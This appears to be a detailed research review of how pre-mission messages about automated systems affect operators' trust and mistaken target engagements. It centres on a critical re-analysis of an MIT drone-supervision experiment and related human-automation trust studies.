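# How pre-mission expectations shape operators' trust in autonomous systems and mistaken target engagement

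## Trust, expectations and mistaken engagements

Operators who supervise autonomous systems (machines or programs that carry out part of a task without step-by-step control) usually learn something about a system before they first use it, whether from a trainer's description, an error rate in a manual or a colleague's complaints. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that this information can change how much operators trust a system and how they use it. Military operators may also have to decide which targets to attack, so a wrong expectation could contribute to a wrongful attack.

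In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Clare (2013) had people supervise several simulated drones searching an area for moving vehicles. Scheduling software worked out which drone went where. Just before the mission, the operators read a page of comments by earlier users of the software. In one version, the comments called it fast and smart, and in another they complained that it made poor decisions. When a drone found a vehicle that might be hostile, the operator had to decide whether to approve a strike.

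Psychologists call a message of this kind a prime, meaning something a person reads, hears or experiences before a task that sets their expectations. A mistaken engagement is an attack on a target that the operator should not have attacked. This includes friendly fire, but also an attack on a real enemy that violates the rules of engagement, the orders on which targets operators may attack and when. In Clare's simulation, the opening orders ruled out destroying any hostile target, so an operator could identify an enemy correctly and still commit an error by firing.

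### Trust and use

The definition of trust that best suits this subject comes from Lee and See, who describe it in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See instead used a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is the attitude in this sequence, workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect what an operator does.

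So a person can use a system without trusting it. Suppose the operator in the example thinks the scheduling software is bad. Within one minute, two new vehicles appear, headquarters sends a question that needs an answer, and the software proposes a new plan. The operator accepts the plan because there is no time to make a better one. In the mission log, this looks the same as trust. Lee and See also describe the reverse, in which operators trust a machine and mean to use it but cannot spare the time to switch it on.

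*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), describes a 1993 laboratory experiment in which workload affected reliance on automation. Participants supervising an automated monitoring task relied on the automation too heavily when they also had two manual tasks, but not when they had nothing else to do. In Clare's simulation, use of the software is even weaker evidence of trust, because operators could neither switch the scheduler off nor directly control individual drones, and so had to use the software to some extent whatever they thought of it.

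"Use" covers different acts, which *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) illustrates with a car that warns of vehicles in the blind spot. Compliance is doing what an alert calls for, as when a driver starts to change lanes without looking, hears the warning and steers back. Reliance is acting on the absence of an alert, as when the driver hears no warning and completes the change without looking. Dependence is the overall measure of both. For a drone operator, compliance might mean attacking a vehicle that software has marked as hostile, and reliance might mean not inspecting a vehicle that it has left unmarked.

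The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanchez in which people whose system made only false alarms almost never complied with its alerts but almost always relied on its silence. People whose system made only misses did the opposite. In another experiment they cite, however, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, so the two are not fully independent. Many papers, including Lee and See's, use "reliance" for any use of automation, so anyone comparing experiments has to check which meaning is intended.

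### Too much trust and too little

How much an operator should trust a machine depends on what the machine can do. Lee and See call the match between trust and the machine's real capability calibration. Overtrust exceeds that capability, while undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of it. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding behaviours, calling over-reliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They also warned that trust, workload and risk interact, and that large differences between people make it hard to predict an individual's use of automation.

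Operators make avoidable errors both when they accept every label that software gives them and when they ignore the labels. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as hostile or friendly and gets 90 right, while an operator judging alone would get 80 right. An operator who follows every label makes 10 errors, and one who ignores the labels makes 20. An operator does best, making fewer than 10 errors, by generally following the software and overruling it when a closer look gives good reason to. If the software got only 70 right, following every label would lead to 30 errors, compared with 20 for ignoring them.

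The operator does not know these figures. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to use a machine by comparing how good it seems with how good their own judgment seems, and that they tend to overrate their own judgment. On this account, a prime that raises the operator's opinion of the software may have no effect if the operator still feels more capable. An experimenter who asks only about trust in the machine would not learn how operators rate their own judgment.

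### Expectations before any experience

People form expectations of a system before they use it, partly from written descriptions. Lee and See report that when an experiment described the purpose of an automated controller in writing, operators had a high level of faith in it before they had seen much of its performance. Mayer and colleagues found that even subtle differences between descriptions of the same kind of system changed people's expectations, and that these changes then affected how much people depended on the system, at least early on.

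Other people's reports can also affect trust, even when they are false. People normally respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings. Lee and See describe a study in which gossip counteracted this slowing by suggesting that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was. Clare's experiment also used other people's reports, in the form of real comments by earlier users, selected for being favourable or unfavourable.

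People also judge a new machine by the category they put it in and by the machines they already know. In one experiment that Lee and See review, pilots, who work with automation daily, trusted and used it more than students did. People also differ in their general tendency to trust automation. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a Georgetown University study of military AI, call this tendency dispositional trust, which varies with age, personality and culture. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. But in other research they cite, American participants had the most positive views of robots, so nationality is a poor substitute for asking the operators.

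Another expectation is that machines rarely make mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would look at 200 photographs of terrain and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Half of the students were told that a computer program would help them, and the rest that they would see the previous participant's answers. Both groups were told that neither helper was perfect. Before seeing either helper at work, students predicted about 14 mistakes in 200 photographs for the program and 46 for the human.

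The researchers later named this belief the perfect automation schema (a schema is a ready-made mental picture of how a kind of thing behaves). If people expect near-perfection, a machine's mistake shocks them and should reduce their trust in it more than the same mistake would reduce their trust in a human helper. High initial trust in a machine would therefore be easily lost.

Later evidence supports the schema less well. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays and told participants that their advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. After mistakes, they were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans. The ranking conflicts with the earlier result less than it may seem to, because the human helper in the soldier task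 was another participant, in effect a novice. The lack of a difference in forgiveness is harder to reconcile with the schema. It seems safest to treat the schema as a starting assumption that some operators hold about some machines, and to measure it before the prime.

### Identifying targets and scheduling drones

The program in the soldier task and the software in Clare's simulation both advise people who look for targets, but they do different jobs. The soldier program scanned each photograph for suspicious contrasts and reported "present" or "absent". Clare's automated scheduler assigned tasks to drones and set their timing. It did not tell friend from foe. The human operator identified the targets from imagery and approved the release of weapons.

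When the identifying program labels a friendly vehicle hostile, an operator who accepts the label and fires has made a mistaken engagement. A scheduler's mistake sends a drone to the wrong place, or to the right places in the wrong order, which wastes time and fuel but does not by itself cause an attack on a friendly vehicle. Trust in a scheduler can therefore affect who gets attacked only indirectly, most plausibly through the operator's time and attention.

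Another possible route is that a prime about one function changes operators' trust in the others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. When it is low, people trust or distrust the system as a whole. An operator who has read that "the software" makes poor decisions may then also doubt the map, the camera feed and the incoming intelligence, although the complaint was only about how it assigned drones. A prime should therefore name the function it is about, and experimenters should ask operators about each function separately.

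### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that high expectations cause mistaken engagements, because an operator who thinks the software is nearly always right will accept a false identification without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In one version of the soldier task, students saw the program's answer before giving their own. They answered wrongly on 27 percent of the photographs where the program was wrong and on 13 percent of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues found the same tendency towards misuse whether the program was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

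The opposite prediction is that low expectations cause mistaken engagements. A distrustful operator may reject good advice, such as a correct warning that a vehicle is friendly, or may be so busy checking and rearranging everything that no attention is left for the targets. Clare describes the second possibility as a loop. Low trust leads the operator to intervene too often, which raises workload, and the overloaded operator loses track of the situation. Performance then falls, which lowers trust further.

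Dzindolet and colleagues also found disuse in another version of the soldier task, in which students gave their own answer before they saw the program's. Afterwards, the students chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own. But this was a single choice about a reward, made after the work was over, and some students explained that it felt fairer to be paid for their own performance, so it is weak evidence that they would have rejected the program's advice on a particular target.

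Without measurements, it is unclear whether operators in combat are more likely to disuse or misuse automated systems. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected disuse, reasoning that people work hardest when failure is lethal, and they cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But their framework also holds that fatigue and many simultaneous tasks push people towards misuse, and both are common in combat.

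The two predictions can also both be true. Mistakes might be frequent at both extremes of trust and rarest in between, in which case an experiment that compares only a favourable message with an unfavourable one could find no difference and miss two real effects. A third group that gets no message helps, since it shows whether either message increased mistakes. The kind of system matters just as much. In the MIT experiment, the operators who had read the unfavourable comments made more mistaken engagements, which fits the prediction about low expectations. But the software there only did scheduling and gave operators no false identifications to accept, so the experiment could not test the usual worry about overtrust in a weapon system.

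## The MIT experiment on priming drone operators

Clare designed the experiment to test whether operators who trusted the scheduler less would search more ground. A computer model of an operator working with the scheduler had predicted that they would, because they would step in more often to guide it. The model made no prediction about mistaken attacks, which were one of several other performance measures in the experiment.

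The prediction was reasonable for this software. The scheduler planned quickly but did not look far ahead, and it could leave remote parts of the map unsearched. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, the operators who covered the most ground were less satisfied with the scheduler's plans than those who covered the least. They also asked for new plans more often, spent less time studying each one and requested more searches in places they chose themselves. Clare took this as a sign that the best operators had understood the scheduler's limits early. The new experiment tested whether a short text could give other operators the same understanding before they started.

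### The missions

Forty-eight students and researchers at MIT took part, 35 men and 13 women aged 18 to 32. Only five had any military experience. Participants earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card.

Each participant ran two 20-minute missions with four simulated vehicles: an unarmed plane, an unarmed helicopter, a boat and an armed plane. The scheduler proposed which vehicle should do each task, and the operator accepted the proposal or kept the old plan. The operator could also request a search at a chosen spot, ask the scheduler for a new plan, try to force a task into that plan, or change how much weight the scheduler gave to different goals. Thirty-five percent of participants later wrote that they had wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

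Ten tanks and boats moved around the map, hidden until a vehicle detected them. Three were friendly, three were hostile and four were of unknown allegiance. The simulated sensors never missed a target or gave a false detection. When a vehicle found something, the operator looked at the sensor information and labelled the target. Messages in a chat window later identified two of the unknown targets as friendly and two as hostile. The operator then had to use the map to work out which target each message referred to and change its label.

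The rules of engagement came through the same chat window and changed every five minutes:

- **Start:** search as much of the area as possible, and do not destroy any hostile targets.
- **Five minutes:** search the two southern quarters of the map, then track the targets already found. Do not destroy any hostile targets.
- **Ten minutes:** track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
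- **Fifteen minutes:** destroy all hostile targets.

For the first ten minutes, therefore, every strike was a mistake. After that, operators could still go wrong by destroying a friendly target.

### The passages

Clare put 16 people in each of three groups. After a slide tutorial, one group read a positive passage about the scheduler, another read a negative passage, and the control group read nothing. Both passages gave one statistic and six comments, all from the same earlier experiment.

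The positive passage began by reporting that 87 percent of earlier users had found the scheduler fast enough for the mission. It included the comments "easy to use and intuitive to work with" and "Where can I get one of these?" The negative passage began by reporting that 53 percent had disagreed with the scheduler's plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand. One user had written that the scheduler "makes some obviously poor decisions", and others had complained about idle vehicles and odd choices of drone.

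Some of the comments also described how users worked with the scheduler. In the positive passage, a user said, "I usually just accepted the plan created by the automated scheduler." In the negative one, a user recalled feeling "like I had to trick it into doing things". Readers could have copied these habits without changing their opinion of the scheduler, so any later difference in behaviour is harder to attribute to trust. The control group also had no neutral text to read, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a passage's content from the effect of reading any comments.

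Clare also varied an on-screen graph that compared the operator's coverage with a reference line. The line was high for half of the participants and low for the other half. In one of each person's two missions, the graph showed the operator's coverage with a two-minute delay. Clare balanced both changes across the three groups.

To get numerical predictions from the model, Clare used the satisfaction ratings of the people who had written the comments. The six who wrote favourable comments had rated the scheduler's plans 12 percent above the average for all earlier users, and the six critics had rated them 23 percent below it. Clare assumed that the passages would shift readers' initial trust by the same percentages. This is a strong assumption, because someone who reads a complaint may be much less dissatisfied than the person who wrote it. The model then predicted that the negative group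 would cover 68.6 percent of the area, the control group 62.7 percent and the positive group 60.3 percent.

### Effects on trust

The positive passage raised trust. Before the two missions, operators rated their trust in the scheduler on a scale from 1 to 7. The positive group averaged 6.19, the control group 5.44 and the negative group 5.13, which put the positive group 13.8 percent above the control group and 20.7 percent above the negative group. Operators rated their trust again every two minutes during the missions. All three averages were lower than before, but the positive group's was still 14.9 percent above the control group's and 24.2 percent above the negative group's.

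All four differences are statistically significant, which by convention means that each has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the passages had no effect.

The negative passage did not clearly lower trust. The negative group's average was about a third of a point below the control group's on the seven-point scale, both before the missions (p = 0.420) and during them (p = 0.300). Clare suggested that the chosen comments may have been too weak. Another suggestion was that people raise their trust in a machine because others praise it, but lower it only after working with the machine themselves.

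The negative passage may also have lowered trust a little, but the experiment was too small to detect the drop reliably. With 16 people in a group, a real difference of a third of a point would usually go unnoticed.

The timing of the first trust rating adds to the uncertainty, because operators gave it after a fifteen-minute practice mission. During the practice, the experimenter walked them through the controls and they saw the scheduler at work. If the negative passage had lowered their trust and the practice had restored some of it, the rating would not have shown the full drop.

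After both missions, the participants answered a 12-question survey about their trust in the scheduler, and the three groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.371). Clare concluded that the effect of the passages had not lasted. This may be right, but the survey used different questions and a different scale from the earlier ratings, and the positive group's average was still the highest and the negative group's the lowest.

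### Coverage and mistaken attacks

The model's main prediction did not hold for the participants as a whole. The three groups covered almost the same share of the area (p = 0.984) and performed similarly on most other measures.

| Average per mission, unless stated | Negative passage | No passage | Positive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, predicted | 68.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Area covered, actual | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
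| Targets found | 86.6% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Time that found targets were tracked | 88.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| Hostile targets correctly destroyed | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Missions with a mistaken destruction (of 32) | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Operators' actions affected coverage a good deal. A mission without human guidance covered 56.2 percent of the area, while participants averaged 63.0 percent and the best reached 85.0 percent. In 17 percent of missions, the operator did worse than the unguided system. However, the passages had no detectable effect on average coverage.

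Operators destroyed at least one target by mistake in 14 of the 96 missions, 11 of them in the negative group. Clare's statistics imply that two of the other three were in the control group and one was in the positive group. About a third of the negative group's missions therefore included a mistaken attack, compared with 6 percent of the control group's and 3 percent of the positive group's. The difference is significant (p = 0.001), but the test treats each person's two missions as independent, and as few as six people could have run the 11 missions.

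The count also combines attacks on friendly targets with forbidden attacks on hostile ones, so it does not measure friendly fire alone.

Many of the errors may have been early attacks on real enemies. The negative group correctly destroyed slightly fewer hostile targets than the other groups, but it made more mistaken attacks (0.5 per mission, compared with 0.1 in each of the other groups). Adding each group's mistaken attacks to its correct ones gives similar totals of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.5. Early attacks would explain this, because an enemy destroyed too soon could not be correctly destroyed later. But the groups' numbers of correct attacks did not differ significantly (p = 0.262), so this is weak evidence.

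### Why the negative group made more mistakes

Clare offered three possible explanations: that the operators were frustrated and broke the rules, that they expected to do badly and so performed badly, and that they had less attention to spare. Clare thought the last was the most likely. The experiment collected data relevant to all three, but the data don't support any of them well.

Frustration does not seem to explain the mistakes. Among participants who saw the high reference line on the graph, 79 percent wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the low line. The high-line group was also much less confident about its performance. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in mistaken attacks (p = 0.834).

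The high line may have produced a different kind of frustration, because people who saw it were upset about falling behind, while those who read the negative passage might have been annoyed with the software. But the negative group showed little sign of annoyance in the surveys after each mission, where its satisfaction with the scheduler's plans did not differ significantly from the other groups' (p = 0.585).

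Low expectations do not explain the mistakes any better. Every two minutes, operators rated how well they expected the system to be performing. The negative group's expectations were lower than the positive group's but almost the same as the control group's (p = 0.693), and the control group made few mistakes. Participants who saw the high reference line also had lower expectations than those who saw the low one, but did not make more mistakes. If people in the negative group had given up or sabotaged their own work, they should also have covered less ground or lost track of more targets, but they did neither. Clare also pointed out that all participants knew that obeying the rules of engagement counted towards the prize.

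The negative group rated the system's actual performance lower than the positive group did (p = 0.031). Clare took this as a sign that the negative group had recognised its mistakes. However, that group had read that the scheduler made poor decisions, which could have lowered its ratings even if it had noticed no mistakes.

Clare also measured operators' spare attention by timing how quickly they responded to five requests in the chat window. Three were questions, and two were instructions to create a search in a particular part of the map. A slow response suggests that the operator was occupied with something else. An operator who is too busy might miss the order not to fire, or might mislabel an unknown target and later attack it.

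| Average response time, in seconds | Negative passage | No passage | Positive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the 5th minute | 19.8 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Question in the 11th minute | 26.9 | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| Question in the 17th minute | 13.6 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| First search instruction | 27.8 | 27.6 | 35.0 |
| Search instruction in the 16th minute | 33.0 | 28.8 | 18.2 |

Clare's argument rests on the questions in the fifth and eleventh minutes, where the negative group was 61 percent and 46 percent slower than the positive group. (For the eleventh minute, the thesis gives p = 0.002 in its main text and p = 0.017 in its appendix, both of which are significant.) But the most important comparison is with the control group, which also made few mistakes. In the eleventh minute, the control group was as slow as the negative group. The negative group was significantly slower than the control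 group on only one of the five tasks, the question in the fifth minute (p = 0.033). With five comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The timing of that one result is suggestive because the second set of orders, which repeated the ban on destroying hostile targets, arrived at five minutes. An operator who was slow to read the chat window then might also have been slow to read the orders. But the ban had been in force since the start of the mission, so an operator who fired without knowing about it would have had to miss or forget the first set of orders as well.

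Clare's other measures also provide no evidence that the negative group was busier. Operators in that group spent 47.8 percent of the mission actively doing something, compared with 46.7 percent in the control group and 44.8 percent in the positive group. Neither this share (p = 0.242) nor the operators' own ratings of their workload (p = 0.572) differed significantly between groups. The groups were about equally accurate at relabelling the unknown targets after the intelligence messages (p = 0.779), so there is no sign that the negative group attacked more friendly vehicles because it had mislabelled more of them.

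Eighteen of the participants, or 38 percent, played computer games at least once a week. Frequent players tended to spend less of the mission busy, probably because they used the controls faster. If a lack of spare attention caused the mistaken attacks, they should have made fewer of them. But they ran 5 of the 14 missions with a mistaken attack, or 36 percent, so they were about as likely to make one as the other participants.

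None of this rules out an effect on attention. A brief lapse could lead to a mistaken attack without changing an average over 20 minutes. Response times in a chat window are also a rough measure of what an operator has noticed. Recording whether each operator had opened and understood the current rules would have been a more direct test.

The trust ratings do not support the conclusion that low trust caused the mistakes, even though the group that read the complaints made most of them. The positive passage clearly raised trust above the control group's level, but the number of missions with mistakes barely changed. The group that read the negative passage made many more mistakes than the control group, but its trust was not measurably lower. If lower trust did lead to those mistakes, the drop was too small to show in the ratings.

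The passage may also have drawn operators' attention away from their orders. People who had just read that they might need to trick the scheduler may have concentrated on its plans, whatever they thought of the scheduler overall. This is speculation, but a future experiment could test it by recording where operators look. The experiment could also compare, within the negative group, the trust ratings of operators who made mistakes with those of operators who did not. If low trust caused the mistakes, the operators who made them should report less trust beforehand.

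### The result for gamers

The passages did not change coverage overall, but Clare found a difference among the 18 gamers. Those who had read the negative passage covered 66.0 percent of the area on average, compared with 59.6 percent for those who had read the positive one. This is a relative improvement of about 10 percent, close to what the model had predicted for all participants.

The gamers' behaviour also fits the model. Gamers who had read the negative passage asked for new plans more often (p = 0.015) and created more searches of their own (p = 0.036) than those who had read the positive one. They averaged 381 mouse clicks per mission, compared with 277 for the positive group. Clare's explanation is that gamers tend to trust automation too much at first, and that the negative passage lowered their trust to a more suitable level. Gamers did start with higher trust than the other participants,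 and it fell to about the others' level as the missions went on.

Gamers who had read the negative passage clicked much more than the control group's average of 299, but here, too, their trust did not differ significantly from that of gamers in the control group, either before the missions (p = 0.781) or during them (p = 0.592). Clare also suggested an explanation for the extra clicking that does not depend on trust. Gamers have learned to take control of characters and vehicles to get the result they want, and the complaints may have triggered that habit.

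The evidence for the gain in coverage is weak. Only five gamers had read the negative passage and six the positive one, and the difference between the groups was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). It was significant among gamers who saw the low reference line (p = 0.046), but that comparison had only eight missions on each side, run by four people.

Clare also decided to analyse gamers separately only after seeing the data. There were good reasons to do so: gaming predicted how busy operators were, and more of the frequent gamers had been given the low reference line than the high one. But researchers who can divide participants by gaming, age, television viewing or military service have several chances to find a difference that is due to luck. The gamer result is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment, with enough gamers and a prediction stated in advance.

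Clare considered the close match between the model and the gamers' results compelling evidence for the model. But each group of gamers had only 10 to 14 missions, so the margin of error was wide enough that quite different predictions could also have matched. The model had also failed for the participants as a whole. The averages imply that nongamers, unlike gamers, covered slightly more of the area after the positive passage (about 64.1 percent) than after the negative one (61.5 percent), though Clare did not find the difference significant. An instructor would therefore have no reason to expect that giving everyone the negative passage would improve searching overall.

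It is also unclear whether gamers could get the benefit without the mistakes. Clare found no significant effect of the passages on mistaken attacks among gamers (p = 0.411), but that test used only the five gamer missions in which a mistake occurred, so it could hardly have detected an effect.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning published part of the work in *Human Factors* in 2015, as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. In the abstract, they report the 10 percent gain among gamers and recommend priming as a possible remedy for gamers' tendency to overtrust automation. Neither this abstract nor that of Clare's thesis mentions the mistaken attacks. The Psychologist's account of the article for a general audience, *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), lists wrongly destroyed targets among the researchers'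 measures, but reports only that overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

Someone who knew the experiment only from these summaries could easily conclude that having operators read a page of complaints is a simple and harmless way to make them more alert.

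## Writing the message that sets expectations

Clare's negative passage had no measurable effect on trust, yet other researchers have lowered people's expectations a lot with a single paragraph. The messages differ in their claims, whose opinion they present, how strongly they are worded and when people receive them. An experimenter has to choose all of these, and the choices limit what the experimenter can conclude from any difference between the groups.

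### Describing a system and its record

In the first of three studies, Mayer and colleagues asked 53 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology how often they would expect an automated system to perform as designed. The students had read only a general definition of automation, and their average answer was about 89 percent. Some had a familiar machine in mind, such as a cash machine. The researchers warned that people may carry expectations from simple machines over to complex ones they have never used.

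About ten minutes later, the students heard a description of a particular system that managed truck loading in a warehouse. The experimenter read it aloud to groups of two to six students, who followed on paper. Twenty-six students heard a favourable description and 27 an unfavourable one. Both descriptions covered the company's history, the technology, the amount of testing and the expected performance, and the researchers matched them for length and amount of information.

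The report's appendix has warehouse descriptions of this kind. In the favourable one, the company has worked in the field since 1975, its product is the industry standard, and the reader should expect no errors. In the unfavourable one, the company started in 2000, its product is an untested first prototype, and the reader should expect low performance with some errors.

| Average expected performance (standard deviation) | Automation in general | The system described | Change, in points |
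|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable description | 90.3% (6.9) | 95.2% (3.9) | +4.9 |
| Unfavourable description | 87.2% (9.3) | 71.5% (19.6) | −15.7 |

The two groups' expectations did not differ significantly at the start (p = 0.18), but after the descriptions they were almost 24 points apart (p < 0.01). The favourable description could not have raised expectations much more, because its group already expected 90 percent.

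The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average, roughly doubled in the group that heard the unfavourable description. One likely reason is that "a low level" could mean 85 percent to one listener and 50 percent to another. A message that gave a figure might keep the answers closer together, though this study did not test one. A vague warning leaves people with very different expectations, so an experimenter will need more participants to detect an effect on behaviour.

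The study's opening question was about automation in general and the later one about a single unfamiliar product, so the changes within each group may not be due to the descriptions alone. A group with a neutral description would have settled this. The descriptions in the appendix also state how well the system should perform, which is what the questionnaire then asked, so some students may have repeated what they had just heard. Mayer and colleagues called their manipulation relatively subtle, but a text that tells students to expect poor performance seems fairly direct.

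Still, a gap of 24 points is large, and any of several differences could explain why Clare's complaints had so much less effect. The experimenter gave the students the warehouse description, which included a forecast, and they answered straight away. Clare's operators read strangers' opinions and rated their trust only after a practice mission. The questions also differed, and a person can expect fewer correct answers from a machine without trusting it much less.

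### Labels and error counts

The message can be as short as a label. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Madhavan and Wiegmann in 2007, in which participants searched X-ray images of luggage for hidden weapons while a program indicated whether a weapon was present. The experimenters called the same program an "expert" for some participants and a "novice" for others.

When the program was right 90 percent of the time, the label affected neither compliance nor reliance. When it was right 70 percent of the time, participants whose program was labelled an "expert" complied with it and relied on it more at first, then did both less after working with it. Perhaps a label affects behaviour only when a system errs often enough that people have to decide whether to follow it. Whatever the reason, experimenters can't assume that a label tested at one level of accuracy will work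 the same way at another.

Error counts allow finer control, because an experimenter can describe the same record in two ways. Clare summarises experiments that did this, by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, 2002) and by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005). In the favourable wording, the aid "usually made about half as many errors as most participants". In the unfavourable wording, it "usually made about 10 errors in 200 trials". Clare reports that the wording could subtly influence how much people relied on the aid.

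Both sentences could be true of the same machine if most participants made about 20 errors, but they give the reader different information. Ten errors in 200 is a 95 percent success rate, which sounds good or bad depending on how well readers think they would do themselves. A student who expects to make five errors will conclude that the aid is worse than no aid. The favourable wording prevents this by comparing the aid with other people, so the difference in reliance could come from the comparison as much as from the tone. "Right on 190 of 200 trials" and "wrong on 10 of 200 trials" would be a cleaner pair because both give the same information.

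The three experiments in the paper by Dzindolet and colleagues involved nearly 275 students. The students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but were more likely to disuse the automated aids in the detection task. A message might therefore raise stated expectations without increasing use.

### Opinions and images

Comments from earlier users, such as those in Clare's passages, are easy to collect and pleasant to read but a poor guide to what a machine can do. Thompson's (2021) US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, divides the influences on trust into rational, affective (emotional) and normative ones. Only the rational influences depend on whether the system deserves trust. Thompson argues that when the others replace them, the resulting trust is unjustified because it would be the same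 whether the machine was good or bad.

Thompson wanted to find ways to make an adversary's troops lose trust in their own AI. The argument applies equally to a briefing by one's own side. Praise from a satisfied user can be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether it is, especially if somebody has picked the six most flattering remarks.

Images can affect how well people use automation without making any claim about its performance. Clare describes a 2008 experiment in which Rice and colleagues showed people pictures of automation with either pleasant or unpleasant associations, then had them identify objects with the help of an automated aid. Those who had seen the pleasant pictures were faster and more accurate.

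The result is only limited support for using cheerful pictures, because the aid was right every time. Anything that made people follow it more readily would also have made them more accurate. If the aid had sometimes labelled a friendly vehicle hostile, the same readiness could have led to mistaken engagements. The gain in speed may not carry over to Clare's operators either, because they had several tasks at once and these participants had only one.

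### Timing and experience

People also form expectations by using a system, so a practice session is also a prime. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Chappell (1997) in which some participants worked for a day with a failure-detection system that made no mistakes. The next day, they and a group of newcomers used a version that was right 90 percent of the time. Fewer of the experienced participants than of the newcomers noticed the first failures.

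A flawless demonstration can therefore undo a careful warning. To measure how a text affects expectations, experimenters should ask participants what they expect of the system right after they read the text and again after practice.

A message can also affect how people respond to mistakes they see later. In a 2002 study of pilots by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, which Mayer and colleagues also describe, some pilots learned beforehand that an automated system was imperfect. After it made errors, they reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who had not been warned. An experimenter who takes measurements only before the task will miss an effect like this.

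### A reference line that misfired

The reference line on Clare's coverage graph was also a message, and it stayed in view throughout the mission. Participants understood it to be the average of earlier users. By the end of the mission, the line rose to 53.2 percent for half of them and 76.6 percent for the rest. Clare had sorted 60 earlier missions by coverage and drawn the low line from the 26 worst and the high line from the 11 best, so neither was a true average of all earlier users.

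The high line was meant to raise operators' expectations so that they would see the system was falling short, trust the scheduler less and step in more often. Clare's computer model predicted that they would then cover 67.5 percent of the area, compared with 62.7 percent for operators with the low line.

Instead, the operators with the high line reported lower expectations. The low-line group gave ratings that were 6.9 percent higher on average (p = 0.032) and also thought the system was performing better (p = 0.034). After each mission, the high-line group was 30 percent less confident in its own performance (p < 0.001). The two groups did not differ significantly in trust in the scheduler or in how often they clicked, and they covered almost the same area (63.2 percent with the high line and 62.8 percent with the low one).

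The operators' comments help explain this. One participant with the high line was always below it and wrote, "I gave up trying to use [the performance plot]". Another complained that the search was mostly out of the operator's control. Participants averaged 63.0 percent, so the typical operator could not reach the high line. The low line had a drawback too, since one participant who stayed above it admitted to having "probably slacked off".

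The wording of the question may also have contributed. Every two minutes, operators rated how well they "expect the system to be performing at this moment". Clare wanted to measure the standard they held the system to, but an operator who had been behind for ten minutes could reasonably have answered with a prediction instead. A questionnaire should ask separately how well operators think the system ought to perform and how well they think it probably will.

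The low-line group also contained more people who gamed often, and they tended to report higher expectations regardless of what else they had seen. The line may therefore not explain all of the gap in expectations. Its effect on frustration is harder to dismiss, because many more of the high-line participants wrote about feeling frustrated. But a line that shows the joint result of operator and software is an unpromising way to change trust in the software, because operators who fall behind can blame themselves.

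### Announcing an AI

Some recent experiments have changed only what people believe about an AI. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people read that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then talk to it for mental-health support. Those who thought it cared about them found it more trustworthy and more effective. Most people who read that it had caring motives believed this, but fewer than half of those who read that it had manipulative motives did.

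The comparison between believers and non-believers needs care because the researchers assigned the statements at random but could not control who believed them. People inclined to see kindness in a chatbot may also be inclined to trust it.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues went further and used no AI at all. Participants solved word puzzles, sometimes believing that an AI was adapting the task to help them, but the difficulty stayed the same. People who thought they had help expected to do better, and afterwards they still thought they had done better. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation may arise because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

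In *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would improve their performance at telling letters apart and told others that the AI would worsen it, though again there was no AI. Both groups still expected to do well with the AI, and a repeat of the experiment confirmed that the negative description had not lowered expectations.

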